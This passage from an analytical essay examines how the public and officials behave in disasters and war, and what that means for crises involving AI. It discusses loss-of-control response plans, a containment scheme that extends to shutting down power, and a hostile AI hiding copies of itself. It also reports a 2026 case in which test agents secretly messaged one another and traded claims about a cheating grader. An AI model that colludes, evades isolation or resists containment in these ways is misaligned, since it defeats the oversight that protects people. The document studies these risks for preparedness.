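Police officers and safety professionals were neutral about whether crowds panic, while the other three groups clearly thought they do. Football stewards, who would have to direct an evacuation, believed most strongly that crowds panic and most favoured coercion. All five groups also thought survivors help one another, so many people evidently believe in both panic and mutual aid. All five thought the authorities were less prone to panic than the crowd.

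Every group opposed restricting information, and the police opposed it most. This is encouraging, and it doesn't fit the simple view that officials distrust the public and the public knows better. But across the whole sample, people who believed more in mass panic were more willing to restrict information. Belief in mass panic accounted for 19 percent of the variation in that willingness, and belief in civil disorder accounted for 23 percent of the variation in support for coercion.

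Some of the questions make people seem to believe in myths more than they do. One item about "contagion" asked whether false rumours spread easily through a crowd, but false rumours did spread after Hurricane Katrina, so agreeing with it is hardly believing a myth. An item on coercion began with the claim that crowds tend to panic. Anyone who rejected that claim would probably reject the rest of the item, which may inflate the link between believing the myths and supporting coercion. The researchers also recruited some of the police through colleagues who were sympathetic to the research, and officers who dislike such research may think differently. Respondents who had been through a mass emergency answered no differently from those who had not, although fewer than half of all respondents said whether they had.

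Drury and colleagues found only two earlier surveys of emergency managers. In one, local emergency directors in a midwestern American state believed that people panic and become helpless. In the other, trainees in Italy were more sceptical than American students but still thought panic and looting were natural reactions to disaster.

### When an announcement does the harm

A flood warning doesn't make the river rise, but a warning about a bank can make the bank fail. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in 1983. Suppose a bank lends out all its deposits. Each dollar it lends grows to $1.10 if the bank waits for the borrower to repay but brings in only 80 cents if the bank has to sell the loan in a hurry. If a fraction $f$ of the deposits leave early, a depositor who waits gets, for each dollar deposited,

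$$\frac{1.1\,(1 - f/0.8)}{1 - f}$$

This is more than a dollar only while $f$ is below about 27 percent. A depositor who expects a smaller share to leave should wait, and one who expects a larger share to leave should hurry to the bank. Either expectation can prove correct, and an announcement can shift everyone from the first to the second.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank truthfully announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed the bank. An official who had feared that the announcement would cause a run would have been right. The customers had good reason to hurry, because they were mostly companies and investors with far more in their accounts than the government insured.

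But secrecy would not have repaired the bank's losses, and it usually fails once insiders start to withdraw their money. The run ended when the government guaranteed all deposits, because depositors no longer had a reason to rush to withdraw. The Federal Reserve's extra banknotes in 1999 were meant to work similarly.

Some AI incidents would present the same difficulty. If an AI had got into a payment system, telling people would let them check their accounts and keep some cash, but they might also empty the cash machines. Officials could reduce that risk by having cash and guarantees ready before they speak. Publishing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it also helps attackers, so researchers often give the manufacturer about 90 days to fix it first. These risks can justify a short delay or leaving out a technical detail, but not keeping quiet about a danger that people could avoid.

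### What AI companies expect

In October 2026 the news site Axios reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months, that is, between April and October 2027.

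OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The rest of Curi's report relies on unnamed sources, so it is good evidence that such planning happens but weaker evidence of what any one company has planned.

The "revolt" in the headline is mainly political. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, will try to shut AI down quickly. They think a shutdown would be difficult because much of the economy depends on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download capable models. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe.

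Nothing in Curi's account suggests that the executives expect looting or people fleeing in terror, so this is not the kind of elite panic seen during Katrina. Their forecast is also plausible, because people usually look for someone to blame when something that others built fails. They would be right to ask what the companies knew, especially if insiders had predicted the event months earlier. Voters who demand a law after a disaster are taking part in ordinary politics, though calling their reaction a revolt makes it sound like a threat to public order.

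It matters more that Curi describes no company plans to help people left without water or a working bank card. They need help in the first days, before most of them have time to argue about regulation. The companies may have such plans and not have mentioned them, but the plans Curi describes concern what happens to the industry.

### How officials might react to an AI

Clarke and Chess's third claim raises the question of how officials would behave if they thought an AI was behind a crisis. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Christopher Whyte, a security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU). According to the VCU Wilder School, where he teaches, almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals played a simulation in which a foreign government interfered in an election in their country. Whyte assigned each of them to one of three versions. In the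 first, human hackers did everything. In the second, the hackers used AI as a tactical aid. In the third, participants learned that a "strategic" AI program was running the operation.

Participants in the first two groups generally followed their training. Those who faced the strategic AI hesitated more, doubted their abilities more and asked for more intelligence before acting. Experience and education affected how people handled the AI-assisted attack but made no difference when the AI was in charge.

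A small group of participants, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely, behaved in the opposite way. They took risks and made decisions that went against their training. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, attributes this to a habit of treating a new technology as a single, all-powerful force. He concludes that making officials more aware of AI would not be enough.

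The hesitation looks a lot like milling. It might be a fatal delay or the right response to an unfamiliar opponent, and we can't tell which from a simulation with no correct answer. The reckless group is harder to interpret because Whyte could assign people to a scenario but not to a belief about AI. People who expect machines to replace them may already have been bolder or more careless. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's account gives the size of the effects, and they differ on who took part. The abstract describes decision-makers from across the United States, while the university also lists Germany, Britain and Slovenia.

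Whyte later ran two more large simulations with military and policy professionals, in which the AI was on their side. The VCU Wilder School reports that the participants again hesitated and wanted more intelligence when the AI had authority to make decisions, but not when it only advised them. So the hesitation doesn't depend on facing a hostile AI. None of these experiments tested how officials would treat the public.

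### Plans for loss of control

Several groups have published plans for responding to an AI that escapes human control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, addresses the recommendations in its summary to governments, AI developers, researchers and the public institutes that test AI models. According to the report, developers should agree on when to raise the alarm and practise doing so, and governments should protect employees who speak up and consider requiring developers to report incidents. These steps would get information from companies to officials faster, but none of the recommendations in the summary covers warning the public.

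Crisis exercises have a similar cast. In RAND's Day After AGI series, players act as the president's most senior security advisers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, the roles include the CIA, the State Department and China. Such exercises can reveal confusion between agencies. But if nobody plays a hospital manager or a group of neighbours, the players have to guess what the public will do, and may well base their guesses on films.

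China has borrowed more from ordinary disaster management. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a four-phase system of prevention, warning, rescue and reconstruction that China has used for natural disasters, major accidents and epidemics. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has adopted a version of it for AI emergencies. Officials therefore have a familiar routine to follow, though much of the technical detail is still missing.

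*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a plan posted on an online forum, schedules public communication for hours 48 to 72, when it "becomes part of containment". This might work if nobody outside the company has noticed the incident. In a blackout, people would start asking one another what had happened within minutes, and by the third day officials would be competing with two days of rumour. Hawaii's emergency agency did considerable harm in 2018 by taking 38 minutes to correct a false missile alert.

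*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), also from RAND, is a partial exception. It suggests that employers, unions, charities and community organizations could strengthen local resilience to shocks from AI and provide credible information about its risks. Groups like these take on new tasks in a disaster, and people may trust them more than they trust an AI company.

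### Switching off the power

The public's behaviour matters even to someone who cares only about stopping the AI, as the most drastic containment plan shows. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures are local, such as isolating a system within one data centre. Class 1 means shutting down computing clusters or parts of the network. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure, including electric power, and is reserved for cases where humanity is about to lose control over its own future. Gruetzemacher mentions that nuclear weapons or a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse could have the same effect.

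Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. It might also last a long time, because a hostile AI could hide copies of itself and start again when the power returned. He wants governments to prepare food, medicine and backup power, partly so that leaders will dare to order a shutdown if necessary. He plans for feeding the public and keeping them alive, but gives them no tasks. None of the 43 works he cites is a study of how people behave in disasters.

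Yet his rule depends on such studies. He proposes that leaders use a class of containment only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the containment would do. How much damage a blackout does depends partly on whether people share food, check on elderly neighbours and keep working at the waterworks. Leaders who expect riots by nightfall will overestimate the damage in the first few days and may wait too long to act. Reading only about the boat evacuation of 11 September may lead leaders to underestimate the damage in the second month.

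Mutual help also has physical limits, since neighbours can't run a dialysis machine by hand when the power fails. Hurricane Maria left much of Puerto Rico without electricity for months, and researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than usual died there between September 2017 and February 2018. The blackout did not cause all of these deaths, because the storm did other damage too.

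Shutting down networks would take away the tools people now use to organize, such as the group chats of Britain's mutual aid volunteers. Officials would lose these tools too, so they would have to explain the shutdown beforehand or have radio broadcasts ready. The Egyptian government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011 to stop protests, but the political scientist Navid Hassanpour found that the protests then spread to more parts of Cairo. He argued that people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. The protests were already growing, so the shutdown may not have caused all of the spread, but it didn't keep people indoors.

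A successful shutdown might also leave lasting bitterness. People would see the deaths and losses it caused, but would have only experts' estimates of the catastrophe it prevented. They would know who had given the order, and could spend years in court over whether it had been necessary. Much the same conditions divided Love Canal and Cordova.

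## Crises with an opponent that adapts

Most disaster research concerns floods, fires and crowd crushes, which can't adapt to how people respond. The nearest precedents for a hostile AI are bombing, invasion and deliberate deception, because they involve a human enemy who can adapt. People under attack have mostly kept working and helping one another, but this alone has seldom stopped the attacker. They have also been easy to mislead when they couldn't check what they heard.

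### Britain under the bombs

In the 1930s the British government expected air raids to kill huge numbers of people and drive many of the survivors to hysteria. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy (1950), traces many of the figures to a 1924 Air Staff estimate, based on German raids in 1917–18, that each ton of bombs would kill or injure 50 people. Officials multiplied 50 by ever larger guesses of how many tons the German air force could drop. By 1937 most senior civil servants no longer knew where the number had come from, but they still used it. That year a planning committee assumed that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million.

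The forecasts of panic had even less evidence behind them. Titmuss went through thousands of official papers and found hardly any sign that the forecasts rested on more than instinct. One of the few facts planners had was that as many as 300,000 Londoners sheltered in underground stations on one night in February 1918. They took this as a sign of weak nerves, although going underground is a sensible response to bombs. In 1938 a committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied 3 to 4 million cases in six months. London's police commissioner asked for about 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds he expected to leave the city.

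German aircraft bombed London almost every night from September 1940 to May 1941, but the expected breakdown did not happen. Titmuss reports in a later chapter, *Argument of Strain*, that fewer people went to hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses, and that the suicide rate among women was a fifth lower in 1941 than before the war. Convictions for drunkenness fell by more than half, though perhaps only because beer was scarce and many young men were away. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, a tenth of the number the planners had assumed would die in the first two months.

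Attendance at work is better evidence, because government researchers studied it in many of the bombed towns. They found that the only important factor in absence for personal reasons was how badly bombs had damaged people's houses. Workers who lost their homes for good stayed away for about six days on average.

In the spring of 1941, thousands of people left cities such as Plymouth and Hull every evening to sleep in the countryside, some in barns. They were afraid of the bombs and wanted a night's sleep. Officials worried that this "trekking" meant morale was collapsing, but trekkers missed no more work than people who slept at home, unless their houses had been seriously damaged. Lancashire's chief constable wrote that the people coming out of Liverpool were cheerful and that he knew of nothing resembling panic.

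If anything, Londoners took too few precautions. Even at the peak, in the autumn of 1940, only about one in seven spent the night in a station or public shelter. In several south London boroughs that German aircraft attacked in December 1940, only about half of the people with a shelter very close by used it, although they had plenty of time to get there. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that if everyone nearby had gone in, the medium-sized bombs it studied would have killed or seriously injured half as many people. Unlike people who linger in a burning building, who often don't know how serious the fire is, Londoners knew what bombs could do, but after three months they had got used to the sirens.

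Titmuss was an official historian, and *Air raids and the crowd* (Jones, 2016) notes that others disagree with him. Angus Calder found evidence of fear and paranoia "bordering on panic", and Clive Ponting attributed the Blitz spirit largely to propaganda and censorship. The psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis wrote one of the main reports on wartime neurosis to convince the American government that Britain hadn't lost its resolve. Tom Harrisson, who helped found the survey organization Mass-Observation, argued that traumatized people went to bed and never saw a doctor.

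Some of the distress did show up as physical illness. Stomach ulcers perforated more often when bombing was heavier. In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues found little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose. They add that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital, which may have kept the numbers down. Soldiers, by contrast, could get away from the front that way. The records therefore rule out a mass breakdown, but there may still have been a great deal of private misery.

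They also describe an attack that most people could expect to survive. By Jones's figures, bombs killed about 0.3 percent of London's population. *Public Panic and Morale*, by Jones, Woolven and colleagues, attributes the public's resilience partly to the number of people who had a job to do in their own defence. It also gives a reason unrelated to how people behaved, which is that the German bombers could not deliver a concentrated attack over a wide area.

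### Germany and Japan

Allied bombers hit Germany much harder. In June and July 1945, American researchers interviewed 3,711 civilians in 34 towns for the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). They concluded that bombing had badly lowered morale, left many people fearful, fatalistic and apathetic, and had not stiffened their resolve. People directed much of their anger at the Nazi government, which had started the air war and couldn't stop the raids. By the start of 1944, three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost.

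Germans in 1945 had good reason to tell an occupying army that they had given up on the Nazis long ago. People in every town had that reason, so comparisons between towns are more trustworthy than individual accounts. The largest drop in morale was between towns that had escaped bombing and towns that had been bombed only lightly. Heavier raids made little further difference, partly because apathetic people were easier to control and partly because those with the lowest morale tended to leave after the first attacks.

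Most Germans still kept going to work, and output per worker fell only somewhat. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey attributes this to habits of obedience and hard work, and to Nazi terror. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one in every 1,200 adults for a political or religious offence. Attendance at work, which looks like good morale in the British records, can therefore also mean that people are afraid to stay at home.

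The American bombing of Japan shows an attacker learning. From November 1944, B-29 bombers attacked aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet, and fewer than one bomb in ten hit the target area. According to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, commanders switched to low-altitude night raids because Japan had few defences against them. On the night of 9 March 1945, the bombers dropped incendiaries from about 7,000 feet and burned 15 square miles of the most crowded part of Tokyo. Police later counted more than 83,000 dead, and many historians think the true number was about 100,000.

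Japanese law required residents to stay and fight fires, and neighbourhood associations had practised doing this with buckets and wet mats. These groups were well organized and cooperative, and many of their members probably died because they did what they had practised. Survivors described crowds from both banks of the Sumida River meeting on the Kototoi Bridge, where the fire caught them. Nobody can estimate how many people in the burning districts panicked or helped others, because too many witnesses died.

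About 8.5 million people, roughly a quarter of Japan's city-dwellers, eventually left the cities, some on their own and some under government schemes. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey reports that 64 percent of Japanese people asked after the surrender said they had reached a point where they felt personally unable to go on with the war. More of them blamed the air raids than any other cause. One person said it had felt like fighting machinery with bamboo.

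But even if public morale had never weakened, it could not have saved Japanese industry. American forces had sunk most of the merchant fleet, so steel mills had no ore and refineries had no oil. The Survey estimated that the blockade alone, without any bombing of cities and factories, would have cut war production by 40 to 50 percent by August 1945.

How well people endure an attack and look after one another is a poor guide to whether they can defeat it. During the Blitz, British civilians' steadiness kept the factories running, but it took pilots, radar operators and gun crews to shoot down bombers, and the nightly raids ended when Hitler turned to the Soviet Union. German and Japanese civilians endured heavier bombing, and their governments lost.

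### Volunteers in Ukraine

In Ukraine, volunteers contributed directly to the fighting as well as to relief. After Russia's full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022, people drove families to railway stations, took in some of the millions who had left their homes, and cooked for soldiers. They also bought body armour, tourniquets, pickup trucks, night-vision equipment and small drones for the army. In June 2022, a foundation run by the television presenter Serhiy Prytula raised about $20 million in three days to buy large Turkish drones. The manufacturer then donated the drones, and the foundation spent much of the money on access to satellite images.

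Of Ukrainians interviewed by Gallup that year, 70 percent said they had given money to charity in the past month, 78 percent had helped a stranger and 37 percent had volunteered. The Charities Aid Foundation, which publishes these figures in its World Giving Index, ranked Ukraine second in the world, up from tenth the year before. Interviewers couldn't reach people in many occupied areas or those who had fled abroad, and "helping a stranger" can mean anything from giving directions to hiding someone from soldiers. Groups such as Come Back Alive had been supplying the army since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so many people who wanted to help in 2022 could join organizations that were already operating.

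The invasion gave people a common threat, which can create a shared identity, but the volunteers also relied on a state that kept functioning. The army held Kyiv, the trains ran, and people could still send money from their phones. Foreign governments and lenders put about $32 billion into Ukraine's budget in 2022, about 1,600 times what the drone appeal raised. Foreign governments also sent weapons that no charity could have bought.

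Communications were just as important. In the first hours of the invasion, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Engineers kept repairing the mobile networks, phone companies let each other's customers use their networks, and the American company SpaceX supplied Starlink satellite terminals. Using the terminals made Ukraine dependent on a private foreign company. In 2022 its head, Elon Musk, refused a request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

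Russia also changed its methods, and in October 2022 it began bombing the power grid systematically. Ukraine's government responded by opening thousands of heated rooms and tents where people could charge a phone and get online. Volunteers helped, but most repairs depended on electrical engineers and on transformers from abroad.

Two cities lost that support. Russian forces surrounded Mariupol in early March 2022, and it soon lost electricity, water and nearly all phone connections. Neighbours cooked together over fires in their courtyards, and some people broke into shops. Volunteers elsewhere had food and vans but couldn't get through. Mstyslav Chernov, one of the last international journalists in the city, thought it fell apart so quickly because people couldn't communicate. That is one witness's judgement, and constant shelling alone would have wrecked most cities.

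In Kherson, which Russian troops occupied in the first week of March, thousands of unarmed residents demonstrated in the main square. Soldiers broke up the protests with tear gas and gunfire and detained some protesters. The occupation ended in November, after the Ukrainian army made the Russian position west of the Dnipro River untenable. Residents showed plenty of courage and solidarity, and some passed information to the Ukrainian army, but they could not have driven the Russian troops out on their own.

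### When crowds can correct a rumour

A crowd can correct a rumour if some members can check it against independent evidence. Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each person who saw the event is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. If five friends all saw the event for themselves, each report triples the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 243 and you should be more than 99 percent sure. Five friends forwarding the same message look almost the same on your phone, but they triple the odds only once, so you should be 75 percent sure.

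Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares two attacks he studied earlier with colleagues. In September 2013, al-Shabaab gunmen attacked the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi. The siege lasted four days, and 67 people died. For *Twitter in the Cross Fire*, Simon, Goldberg and colleagues (2014) collected 67,849 tweets. Two included photographs said to show the attackers, and users shared these tweets 106 times. The pictures actually showed members of the Kenyan security forces, and news organizations published them with a correct description. Many users later deleted the pictures, most probably because they had realized their mistake.

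In June 2014, kidnappers seized three Israeli teenagers in the West Bank, and searchers later found them dead. A court banned publication of any information about the case, including the ban itself. Simon, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Kidnapping WhatsApp*, tracked 13 rumours about the kidnapping. Officials neither corrected nor refuted any of them, and people had no public source to check them against. One rumour gained credibility because its author had worded it like a statement from the army's spokesperson.

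Simon concludes that crowds correct errors only when they can check a claim. This is plausible, and he also cites research on an earthquake in which Twitter users questioned or denied false rumours more often than true reports. But the two attacks support his conclusion less than the contrast between them suggests. The Westgate example rests on two tweets, and nobody asked the users why they had deleted them. Correction was also slow, since the photographs stayed up for about two days and 81 of the 106 shares came in the first half hour. Kenyan officials issued no corrections either, so the crowd's advantage in Nairobi was that it had other photographs and news reports to look at.

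Nine of the 13 WhatsApp rumours also turned out to be true, an unusually high share according to The Jerusalem Post's *BGU research says gag orders don't stop rumor mills during emergencies*. Soldiers, emergency workers and journalists were among those spreading them. Because of the ban, people could not tell these nine from the rest. Rumours also reached soldiers who were still searching and made them doubt that the search was necessary. Bear (2014), in *Fake WhatsApp Message Terrifies Kidnap Family*, reported that one invented update reached a relative of the boys. The family could establish that it was false, which hardly anyone else was able to do.

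People may keep spreading a source's mistake after the source has corrected it. Jong and Dückers (2016), in *Self-correcting mechanisms and echo-effects in social media*, studied 58,931 tweets about a gunman who had entered a Dutch newsroom. Two of the rumours began as jokes. People also kept sharing a source's old tweets after that source had posted newer facts.

An opponent makes checking both more necessary and riskier. During the Westgate siege, bystanders and reporters posted pictures of soldiers and helicopters preparing to attack. The pictures helped the public follow events, but the gunmen could see them too. Simon and colleagues suspect that this may have prolonged the siege, though they have no direct evidence that the gunmen looked at the pictures. Al-Shabaab was certainly using Twitter, and it opened new accounts when the company suspended its old ones. The researchers followed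 three of the accounts over five days.

Ukraine was in a more favourable position on 16 March 2022, when hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell soldiers to surrender. The fake was clumsy, the government had already warned people to expect one, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video denying it. His denial worked because he was free, online and using accounts that people already followed.

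Knowing who sent a message doesn't show that it is true. Simon describes a case from 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on a test, found a way to exchange messages. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. Many agents also assured one another that a grader would check the record of their work for cheating, but no such check took place. A signature could prove which agent had repeated this claim, but none of the agents had any evidence for it.

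### False information and disaster relief

Disaster agencies now face false information even when nobody has attacked. After wildfires killed more than 100 people on Maui in August 2023, thousands of social media users claimed that the government had started the fires with a laser. Accounts linked to China blamed a "weather weapon", and some of their pictures seem to have come from AI image generators. A rumour that FEMA would take the homes of people who applied for aid did more to discourage survivors from seeking help. Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that such rumours slow relief and spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up.

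A clear example of this effect comes from North Carolina in October 2024, where many people had heard that FEMA was withholding supplies or seizing land after Hurricane Helene. When officials received a report that armed militia were hunting FEMA staff, the agency stopped going door to door in some areas and worked from fixed sites for a few days. Police arrested one armed man, but the report of a militia was false. Together with the false reports about FEMA, it delayed the agency's work, and officials too had acted on something they couldn't immediately check.

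AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce. When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, dozens of AI-made videos circulated, including some of sharks in a hotel pool, and the information minister asked people to rely on official channels. Most of the people who made the videos probably wanted views, and nobody has shown that the videos delayed any aid.

A fake picture did stop trains in England that December. After a small earthquake, an image that seemed to be AI-made showed heavy damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail halted traffic for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, which was intact, and 32 trains ran late. Stopping the trains was the right decision given what the company knew. The error was easy to correct because staff could go and look at the one bridge involved. Fifty such pictures on one night would have taken far more of the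 inspectors' time.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Evidence from bombing and invasion probably overstates how well people could resist a hostile AI, because human enemies knew little about the people they were attacking. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found that neither the German government nor the Allied command had accurate figures on how raids affected morale. It concluded that lighter raids over a wider area would have lowered morale more for the same tonnage, and that better information might have made the effect "appreciably greater, perhaps even crucial". An AI system with access to people's messages and records could gather much more information about how they were responding, and sooner.

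Human enemies also needed other people to obey them. A bombing campaign requires air crews, mechanics and munitions workers, and an occupation requires local officials. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or reveal what they know. The Nazi government had to arrest large numbers of its own citizens to keep the rest obedient. An AI that depended on people to run its power stations and factories would have the same weakness. In stories such as *AI 2027*, the AI attacks only after it no longer needs people, a situation with no precedent in any war.

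Finally, human deceivers could seldom pose as a victim's own neighbours on a large scale. Even without impersonation, people can be misled because they tend to trust those close to them. In August 2012, text messages warned people from north-eastern India living in Bangalore that Muslims were about to attack them. Thousands crowded onto trains home, but the attacks never came. People were more likely to believe the warning if it came from someone they were close to. Whoever started it had to rely on real friends and relatives to pass it on, and any of them could have asked where it came from. AI can now imitate a particular person's voice and writing and hold thousands of conversations at once.

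That would undermine milling, since people who doubt a warning usually turn to someone they know. It would do less harm where people can walk next door and ask, as wartime Londoners and the families in Mariupol's courtyards could, though a neighbour often knows no more than they do about what is happening across the city.

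## Which findings carry over to crises caused by AI

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email, American air traffic control, several large banks and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) broke down. Rushed repairs to security flaws that AI had discovered may have caused some of the failures. People worried, asked one another what was going on and bought bottled water, much as disaster researchers would expect. The findings about ordinary people should carry over well to outages like these. They fit an engineered pandemic less well and are of little use for understanding a secret attack or a slow loss of human influence.

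### Six days in November

Microsoft's email and office software failed on Thursday 12 November. *AI: ‘Vulnageddon’ Arrives* (Parekh, 2026) puts the number of users without email at more than 450 million. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) describes a daylong outage, but *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes days without Outlook and Teams. On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every plane in the country for more than four hours. Over the next few days, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, United Airlines delayed flights, Apple's payment service went down, and the NSA lost its internal network for classified messages.

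People had reasons to suspect an attack. Hackers had hit hundreds of companies and institutions the month before, according to *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages* (Ma, 2026). But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the outages were separate and not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the homeland security secretary was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack". Still, the White House removed its national cyber director the day after Clayton's testimony, and a day later CNN reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its crime database.

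The best-documented failure has no known connection to AI. On 1 December Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House subcommittee that a contractor's technician had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the technician came back on 13 November, didn't realize that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. Signals then flooded a backup copper line and shut down the network. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford's finding is still preliminary, but both explanations concern a modernization project, not a repair to a security flaw.

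There is a stronger case that AI was involved in the outages at the banks and the NSA. AI models find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and companies hurry to install the fixes, called patches, before attackers use similar models to exploit the flaws. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors for this work, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. The *Washington Sun*, a news site, reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same.

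*Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, rates the story unproven. The *Sun* relied on three anonymous sources, and explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict their account. The public has had only second-hand accounts of what Congress heard. The claim may still be true, and banks and intelligence agencies have little reason to publicize a botched security repair.

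The official denials don't settle the matter, because officials were mainly denying an attack. A patch that goes wrong is a maintenance failure rather than an attack, so Clayton and Warner's spokesperson could both be right. Such failures also happen without AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. If AI contributed in November 2026, it probably did so by making patches more numerous and more urgent. Nobody has produced evidence that an AI system was pursuing its own goals.

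### What people did

Shoppers at Costco and Walmart stocked up on emergency supplies, including propane, bottled water and camping gear (Mion, 2026, *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages*) and generators and canned goods (CBS News, *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters*). Ma writes that alarming news had pushed many Americans "into panic mode", but this uses "panic" loosely, since nobody in these reports fled or abandoned anyone.

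Buying water was also close to what officials elsewhere were recommending. The British government was urging households to keep enough canned food, bottled water and cash for three days of disruption. In *Trust, but prepare*, a column for Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) gave Americans similar advice and told them to resist the temptation to panic.

It isn't clear how much sales rose, or whether many households bought a little extra or a few bought a lot. Household purchase records could show this, as they did for the empty shelves in Britain in March 2020.

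There is even less evidence about cash. One FEMA official told the *Washington Post* about taking out extra money. The activist Laura Loomer, who blamed foreign enemies without evidence, urged Americans to keep cash on hand. No published figures show whether withdrawals rose nationally, so we can't tell whether the bank outages came close to causing a run.

Much of what reporters saw was milling. A second FEMA official said that former classmates kept asking whether they should prepare for an emergency. A 68-year-old man stuck at Newark airport wondered aloud to a reporter whether it was all part of some attack. Karoline Leavitt, a former White House press secretary, said she had been checking her bank account "with a little bit of worry". The classmates sensibly asked someone likely to be well informed, but the FEMA officials also had doubts about whether the outages were a coincidence.

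Polls from the following week show how widespread these doubts were. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65 percent were worried about major cyberattacks, including 27 percent who were very worried. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46 percent of voters thought the failures were no coincidence. Voters could think this without believing a false rumour, since a wave of rushed patches would also be a common cause. The Economist/YouGov questionnaire (2026), which went to 1,623 US citizens, separates the two ideas better by asking in one question whether the outages were related and in another whether a cyberattack had stopped air traffic.

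Reporters wrote little about people helping one another, but that isn't evidence that people were selfish. Stranded passengers may have shared phone chargers and taxis, though nobody seems to have counted how often. Most of the failures were short, so relatively few people needed much help. The outages fit what researchers know about panic and milling, but they are a weak test of the findings about mutual aid.

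### Worry, protest and violence

Strong reactions to AI differ widely, though people often call them all "panic". The public alarm about AI in September 2026 was worry, a feeling that may lead someone to write to a politician, buy a generator or do nothing at all. The open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026 was organized protest. People had to draft it, agree on the wording and collect signatures, which takes patience and cooperation. One protester refused food for weeks outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025, which also took patience.

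The people who attacked the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in April 2026 had to choose a target, find the address and go there, so the attacks weren't flight driven by acute fear, whatever the motive. The actions of a handful of attackers also can't show how millions of people would behave in a blackout.

Officials need to tell these reactions apart because each calls for a different response. Clear information may relieve worry, but it won't necessarily end a protest, since the protesters may understand the facts and object to them. An official who sees protesters as a panicking crowd will be tempted to calm them instead of answering their objections. Officials may also start to fear people who are only stocking up on water if they take one firebombing as a sign of how the public feels.

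### Six conditions for cooperation

Research on disasters, crowds and war suggests six conditions under which people in danger are likely to help one another and organize. This list is an inference from the studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. People recognize the threat. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some workers stayed at their desks for hours because they hadn't grasped that they needed to leave.
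2. They see that they share a common fate. Passengers on the bombed London trains did, whereas residents of Love Canal couldn't agree on who was in danger.
3. Useful action is within reach. Neighbours in Kobe could lift rubble, and ferry captains in New York had boats.
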